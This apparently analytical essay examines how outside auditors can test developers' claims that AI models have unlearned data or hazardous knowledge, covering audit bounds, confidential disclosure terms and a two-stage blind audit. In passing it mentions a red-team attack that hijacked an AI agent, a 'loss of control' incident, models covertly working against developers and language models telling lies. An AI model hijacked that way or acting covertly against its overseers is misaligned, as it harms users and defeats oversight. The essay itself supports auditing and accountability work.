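The experiments used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and a model trained on Shakespeare's plays to predict text one character at a time. For methods without a valid guarantee, the auditor was asked about individual images or small pieces of text instead of large groups. One version of the image test used a randomly chosen forget set, and the other used a forget set taken mostly from categories missing from the retain set.

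| Method | Images, random forget set | Images, mostly separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

Lower bounds above 50 were common on the images, but the highest on Shakespeare was about 16. By contrast, a certified method called model clipping gave bounds of about zero at every setting, though Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested it only on the images.

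Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed much of this. With a random forget set, the classifier fine-tuned on the retain set correctly labeled 59% of the forgotten images and 53% of images it had never seen. The small gap suggests fairly good forgetting, but the auditor's lower bound of 81.5 is far beyond any useful guarantee.

The Hessian-based method is called "certified", but its guarantee assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and the method gave the largest bound of all on the images. An auditor who knows which method the developer used can check whether the conditions of its proof hold without running anything.

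Settings also affected the results. One method alternates between training on the retain set and pushing away from the forget set. When the forget set came from mostly separate categories, the method's lower bound was 0 if it pushed after every training step, 18 if after every second step and 66 if after every fourth. An auditor who knew the method's name but not this setting would not know which of these results to expect.

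### What a lower bound near zero means

A bound near zero means the audit found no evidence against the claim, but ε itself may not be near zero. Some of the methods without a guarantee also scored about zero.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried model clipping with target values of ε up to 100,000, at which the proof limits almost nothing, and the audit still found nothing. Either the method removes data far better than its proof guarantees or the audit is too weak to detect the failure. On two simpler problems with convex losses, where they expected a closer match, the audit gave a lower bound of about 2.5 for a target of 10 in one and about 2.3 for a target of 100 in the other.

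The audit of certified methods also can't report a lower bound above about 3.2, which is what the paper's formula gives when the auditor guesses all six groups correctly in all 100 runs. Comparing this audit's zeros for model clipping directly with the lower bounds in the 80s for fine-tuning is therefore misleading. The zeros are still informative because they are well below 3.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large groups because they expected smaller ones to leave the auditor guessing at random.

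The audit's main results also assume that δ is zero, while the certified methods add normally distributed noise and have guarantees with a δ above zero. A high bound would therefore be strong evidence that a method fails the stricter guarantee, where δ is zero, but wouldn't disprove the weaker one its designers proved.

### Random noise as a key

The auditor in this study is close to the enemy that Kerckhoffs and Shannon had in mind, who knows everything about the system except the key. Here the key is the random noise, which is a better key than the hyperparameters or the layer could be. The developer can publish the algorithm, the amount of noise and the value of ε, and the guarantee still holds as long as the noise that was drawn stays secret. In the hospital example, somebody who learned that the random number was 1.5 could subtract it from 46.7, get 45.2, and see that the hospital hadn't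 retrained the model.

Nobody needs this key to use the model, however, so the developer should destroy it after the run. If the developer keeps the noise, the guarantee covers everyone except the developer, which is a milder form of the coin trick with the World Health Organization's founding year. The guarantee also doesn't cover anyone who has both the original weights and the unlearned model.

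The noise usually comes from a seed, which also has to be long enough to resist guessing. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and somebody who knew everything else about the run could in principle try them all. A developer should therefore use a seed of at least 128 random bits, not a predictable number such as 42.

The auditor would normally want the seed to repeat the run, but the seed would also reveal the noise. If the developer chose the seed in secret, it could try many seeds and keep a convenient one. One solution is for the developer to commit to a secret number before the auditor sends a random one. The procedure then combines the two into the seed, so the developer can't choose it and the auditor doesn't know it. Trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the run used this seed and added the right amount of noise. A proof of execution is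 much more useful here than it is for RMU, because there is also a theorem about what the procedure does.

### Large models and whole fields of knowledge

The first obstacle to using this approach on large language models is the amount of computation it takes. To audit model clipping, Sarmasarkar and colleagues made 50 practice runs for each of the 20 arrangements and then 100 test runs, a total of 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. Their audits of the other methods took 60. These numbers are manageable for a small image classifier, but nobody will train a frontier model even 60 times to check one deletion. An auditor could run the procedure on a small model, or treat fine-tuning on invented facts as the training stage, but the results might not carry over to knowledge that a large model learned in its original training.

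The proofs also don't extend to large language models. Most certified methods need a convex loss, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful that work without one. One of these, rewind-to-delete, is proven only for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is impractical for a language model trained on trillions of words.

A bigger problem is that the definition covers only the removal of specific documents. It compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set, which may have learned a great deal about the subject from other documents. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 papers on making viruses more transmissible and removes them with a perfect guarantee, so that both ε and δ are zero. If the training data contained another 4,000 papers on the subject, the result is equivalent to a model trained on 4,000 papers instead of 5,000. The developer could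 truthfully say it had unlearned every paper on its list, but the model could still explain most of what the listed papers contained.

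## Why developers withhold methods, and terms for confidential disclosure

An auditor can check a method only after the developer has described it, and developers have reasons to withhold that description. It might reveal trade secrets, help attackers, or become evidence in court if the removal claim turns out to be false, and the auditor might leak it. A reason that justifies not publishing a method doesn't always justify withholding it from one auditor who has promised to keep it confidential.

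### Trade secrets

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute or training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the information to outside evaluators and lets them share evidence and conclusions. Anthropic therefore treats commercial sensitivity as a reason not to publish information, but not generally as a reason to refuse confidential disclosure.

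Trade secret law also gives developers a reason not to publish their methods, because it usually protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing a method ends that protection permanently, while sharing it under a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't.

How much a developer would lose by disclosing its method depends on what the method is. RMU and NPO are already public, so a developer that used one of them has only its settings to protect. A developer that has invented a better method has more to lose, because a rival could copy it from a one-page description. Data filtering, the cleanest kind of removal, may require the most sensitive disclosure. A developer can describe its filter without sharing any training data, but an auditor who wants to know what the filter missed has to search the data, which may be among the company's most valuable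 secrets.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more principled case for limiting access. They think auditors should at least be able to query a model but often don't need access to the whole training pipeline. An audit that uses only queries exposes no proprietary algorithm and costs less. It also doesn't depend on the system's internals, so auditors don't have to redesign it when the developer changes the training. They argue that audits tailored to each system's features wouldn't scale.

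This argument works well for tasks like checking recruitment software for bias, Cen and Alur's main example, because the harm is in the outputs. But a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge is about its weights. Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single attack strategy would have broken all the defences they studied, so a standardised audit of unlearning would be cheap partly because it would miss some failures. Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't enough in every context.

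The information a developer wants to keep secret can be the same information an auditor needs as evidence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person who knows about the companies' past dealings with evaluators said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In unlearning the overlap is almost complete, because an auditor needs to know the layer and strength to choose a test, and a rival would copy those same settings.

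### Help to attackers

A developer might argue that any description of its method would also show people how to undo the unlearning. This has some merit as a reason not to publish the method, especially if the company offers only a chat service or the description includes the forget set. It is a much weaker reason not to tell an auditor, who isn't trying to misuse the model and may find a weakness before an attacker does.

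OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case of this in a different kind of system. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. This helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built. The team then attacked the released version and found two new vulnerabilities, which could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

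The team first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Nobody gave the same task to a team without early access, so the case doesn't measure how much the inside knowledge helped. It does show that a developer told outsiders about a protected system and ended up with a safer one. A developer that plans to release its weights would need to tell the auditor beforehand.

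### Legal exposure

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer whose removal claim failed might face a similar suit, or complaints from customers who had relied on the claim, and its records could become evidence. A log showing that 19 of 20 settings left the knowledge intact would look bad in court, particularly if the developer had announced the twentieth as a success.

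Unlike the fear of copying, this fear also gives developers a reason to avoid confidential disclosure. The reason may even be stronger there, because an auditor would ask to see failed runs that a published description would probably leave out. But from the public's point of view, it's a poor reason to withhold methods. Casper and colleagues argue that documentation makes it easier to hold developers accountable, and that the prospect of scrutiny can deter them from taking risks.

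Companies do have a motive for doing less than they claim. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a company that has to delete personal data from a model and an auditor who may inspect it. Deletion makes the model worse, by an amount they write as:

u(ε) = −Gη²/ε

Here ε is the parameter from certified unlearning, where smaller means more thorough deletion, η is the share of the training data that the company has to delete, and G depends on the model. Halving ε doubles the loss in quality, and doubling η quadruples it. The auditor can't observe ε directly, so the company is tempted to choose a large one and hope that no test catches it. Lin and colleagues point to Everalbum and Clearview AI, which kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it. Their formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, so the exact numbers don't apply to a large language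 model, though the temptation probably does.

For an honest developer, most of the legal risk comes from the claim itself. If the developer shows its method to an auditor before announcing anything, and the auditor recovers the knowledge, the developer can replace its claim that the knowledge is absent with a modest claim about what recovering it costs. Similarly, in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect auditors and companies to work together closely enough that a company can fix problems before the results come out, and they want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors. Disclosing the method after a public claim is riskier, since a bad result then proves that the developer has already misled people.

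### Leaks through the auditor

The companies worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources described two safeguards under discussion. Company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators would not be allowed to work inside two companies at once.

Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. They also note that other industries manage sensitive inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who examine nuclear facilities on site. Brundage and colleagues, however, warn that information could leak between companies that share an auditor, and note that at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

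Of the four reasons, the risk of a leak is the most direct argument against confidential disclosure, but it is a matter of degree and the terms of the audit can reduce it. The safeguards that protect weights may not protect methods, though. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, and a company can keep them on its own servers while auditors run tests through an interface. An auditor who reads an unlearning recipe such as "RMU, layer 7, strength 6.5" in a secure room can still remember it afterward, so a developer has to rely mainly on contracts, professional penalties and a small number of readers.

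Companies also limit what their staff tell outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, such dismissals will make employees less forthcoming with auditors who rely on them to mention a discarded run or an unreported setting.

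### What developers share now

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few got early or privileged access, but it was usually still limited to queries. Companies' published reports often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names.

Government testers had somewhat more access. According to TMCnet's summary of OpenAI's post, the company supported the UK AI Security Institute's work on biological misuse by giving it internal policy documents, prototypes, versions of models with some protections lifted, and access to the step-by-step reasoning of monitoring models. The institute met OpenAI weekly and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, retraining and changes in policy enforcement.

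A developer can easily switch off a filter so that a tester can compare the model with and without it. Unlearning can't be switched off, and the nearest equivalent is to give the tester the original weights. An arrangement that works well for filters would therefore have to include those weights to cover removal claims, and sharing them is rather dangerous.

This kind of access is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

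Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, each requiring more access and costing more than the last. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor learns about training | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of logs, parts of the training data | $1 million or more |
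| 3 | Years | All the training data, detailed logs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | As level 3, with records that show tampering | Several million dollars a year |

They regard level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, an auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so a developer could disclose its unlearning method in a sentence that nobody checks. A level 2 audit can catch a company that reports only its favourable results, which matters if the developer tried many settings, but it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

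### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, companies have started to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic has begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all of which study or test AI models. OpenAI's list of what they may receive, quoted by ITPro, depends on the needs of each evaluation and includes source code, training data, technical documentation and model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

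That covers nearly everything an informed auditor of unlearning would want, but none of the four organizations is assigned to check that a model has lost specified knowledge. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will monitor training runs, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of alignment.

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though Apollo says the company has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. If the same terms applied to an audit of a removal claim, a developer could agree to the audit and still withhold the unlearning method as intellectual property.

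In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't see the company's internal messages and may talk freely only to approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

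The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how such limits work in practice. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data.

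An auditor of unlearning could have the same problem with the record of training runs. Gaps in a set of transcripts may be visible from the surrounding conversations, but a missing run isn't obvious unless the auditor can also see how the company used its computers.

METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Auditors who know they may not be invited back after a harsh report are under pressure to soften it, even though no contract mentions this.

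### What authorities can demand

Regulators have stronger powers than auditors hired by a company. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models, who must keep technical documentation covering their training methods and main design choices. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code. These powers seem to cover unlearning methods. The act also requires those who enforce it to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential.

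These powers belong to the Commission, and an auditor hired by the developer can't use them. But companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

The position is clearer for personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its work, and the authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy. Cen and Alur put the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that says it has unlearned somebody's medical records would have a hard time refusing to tell the authority how.

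California gives more weight to secrecy. Its consumer privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments, but Cen and Alur note that it doesn't oblige them to divulge trade secrets in doing so. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but lets them redact trade secrets if they describe the redactions and keep the full text. As passed, it doesn't give outside auditors a right of entry. It also requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger this duty, because the law defines a critical safety incident in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

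In September 2026, leaders of the largest US companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary, and Reuters reports that the one-page text doesn't cover how the reviews should work. So auditors in the US usually have to negotiate to learn an unlearning method.

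### When a developer refuses

An auditor without legal powers can still decide how to interpret a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that there be a fair process for settling disputes. Accounting standards are a useful model because an accountant who can't get enough evidence issues a qualified opinion or declines to give one, without accusing the company of fraud.

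Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption and stands until the evidence overturns it. If the auditor presumes that the knowledge is gone, a weak audit that finds nothing leaves the developer's claim standing, so the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the knowledge is still there, the same result does little to overturn that presumption, and the developer has a reason to explain the method so that the auditor can run a stronger audit.

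The second presumption seems right for absence claims about large language models, given the poor record of approximate methods. Developers might object that they can't prove a negative and would stop inviting auditors who ask them to. That is a real drawback, but auditors don't have to either endorse or reject the claim. They could write that they recovered nothing in 200 hours of fine-tuning without knowing the method, and that they have no opinion on whether the knowledge is absent.

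### Terms for telling an auditor in confidence

The simplest arrangement is a **non-disclosure agreement**, under which the developer sends its description, code and settings to the auditor. Companies already share secrets this way with accountants and potential buyers. It costs little and lets the auditor work with their own tools. But a leak is hard to trace, especially if a rival could have developed the method independently. The agreement can also limit what the auditor publishes. A contract seen by Reuters lets a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

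A good agreement would require the auditor to keep the layer and the loss function secret, but let them publish which claim they tested, whether they knew the method, what tests they ran in general terms, and what they recovered. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly do this. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence behind the conclusions, but that Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

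**On-site reading** is stricter. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the auditing team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive agreement. They compare this with company mergers, where a "clean team" sees confidential information but stays out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. For unlearning, one person could read the code in a supervised room and then tell colleagues which tests to run without telling them why. This limits how many people know the method, though the list of tests still gives the colleagues a fair idea of it. It also makes the tests worse, because the colleagues can't adapt them when something unexpected happens. The developer may also learn the auditor's plans and prepare for them.

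**Embedded evaluators** stay for months and can see runs as they happen, including those the developer discards. They may also hear about settings that nobody wrote down. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this arrangement gives deeper and more flexible access than others, under stronger security controls, and recommends that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. Apollo's first project puts six people inside OpenAI for four months. Those 24 person-months would be a lot of work for checking a single unlearning run.

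Evaluators' independence matters more the longer they stay, because readers who can't see the method have to trust the evaluators who saw it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

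With **runnable access**, the auditor uses the unlearning procedure without reading it. Casper and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which auditors develop tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data. This avoids handing over either the weights or the method. The software takes work to build, and the auditor still needs some proof that the procedure they ran is the one that produced the model. Brundage and colleagues mention an early trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute tested a system for mutually private evaluation using protected hardware, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

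### Trading the method for something else

A developer that won't reveal its method could offer something in return, such as more computing power or deeper access to the weights. Goyal and colleagues encourage such bargaining, but their evidence doesn't yet show how much an auditor would need in exchange for an unlearning method. Besides the two tasks described earlier, estimating fairness and catching swapped responses, they studied how well small neural networks detect lies told by four language models. Most of the benefit of access came from the first step into a model's hidden layers, while more data and compute helped modestly. When the detector hadn't trained on that kind of lie, more access didn't always help, but more compute still did. None of the three case studies covers unlearning, and "compute" in them means the size of the auditor's detector, not the number of fine-tuning runs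 the auditor can do.

Such a trade could still be fair for ordinary unlearning, where the weights and several hundred fine-tuning trials would probably help an auditor more than a description of RMU would. For a hardened model, extra trials are a poor substitute for a list of the attacks the developer trained against.

### A blind audit followed by an informed one

An informed auditor, unlike a blind one, is tempted to test only the method the developer named. If the description is false or incomplete, the auditor may spend the whole budget attacking a method the developer didn't use.

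Suppose, with invented numbers, that generic tests catch 60% of models that only suppress the knowledge. Tests designed for the named method catch 90% when the developer's description is accurate, but only 30% when it leaves out something important. If one description in ten is misleading, an auditor who runs only the designed tests catches 84% overall, which looks like a clear improvement. But among the developers who gave misleading descriptions, who most need an audit, the designed tests catch half as many as the generic tests would have.

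Running the audit in two stages deals with this:

1. The developer writes down its method and gives the auditor a hash of the description.
2. A blind team tests the model with an agreed budget and records what it recovered.
3. The developer reveals the description, and the auditor checks it against the hash.
4. An informed team tests the model with the same budget, and the auditor publishes both results.

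The blind stage has to come first because people can't forget the method once they know it. Its result also estimates what an outsider who doesn't know the method could do. Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 28% after. The blind team raises the score to 35%, recovering about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and the informed team raises it to 58%, recovering about four fifths. The developer's claim that the knowledge is absent is then false, and most of the protection against outsiders came from secrecy. If the informed team had reached only 36%, secrecy would have added almost no protection.

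The comparison is fair only if the two teams are equally skilled and work separately. If the same people do both stages, they have had more time with the model by the second, and some of their improvement would have happened without the description.

Developers may find this arrangement easier to accept than immediate disclosure, because they do not have to reveal their method if an absence claim fails the blind stage. In the earlier example, a blind auditor with the weights caught 59 of 100 models, so only the other 41 developers would have had to reveal anything. A cost claim always needs the second stage, because it must be judged by the effort required of someone who knows the method.

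The developer should know how much testing to expect, but not which tests the auditor will run. Lin and colleagues find that an auditor gets better value from inspections by announcing their intensity in advance than by keeping it secret, because the company responds to the commitment. (They call this "disclosed auditing", but it means disclosing the inspection policy, not the developer's method.) Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in environments where the company can't observe or influence the tests, so that it can't train the model to pass them.

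Hiring a second team would double the price of a level 1 audit, from $300,000–600,000 to $600,000–1.2 million, if the second stage cost as much as the first. Blind teams are also scarce. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, and a group that reaches the second stage is no longer blind to that developer's method. A developer that used the same method on its next model would need a different group for the first stage.
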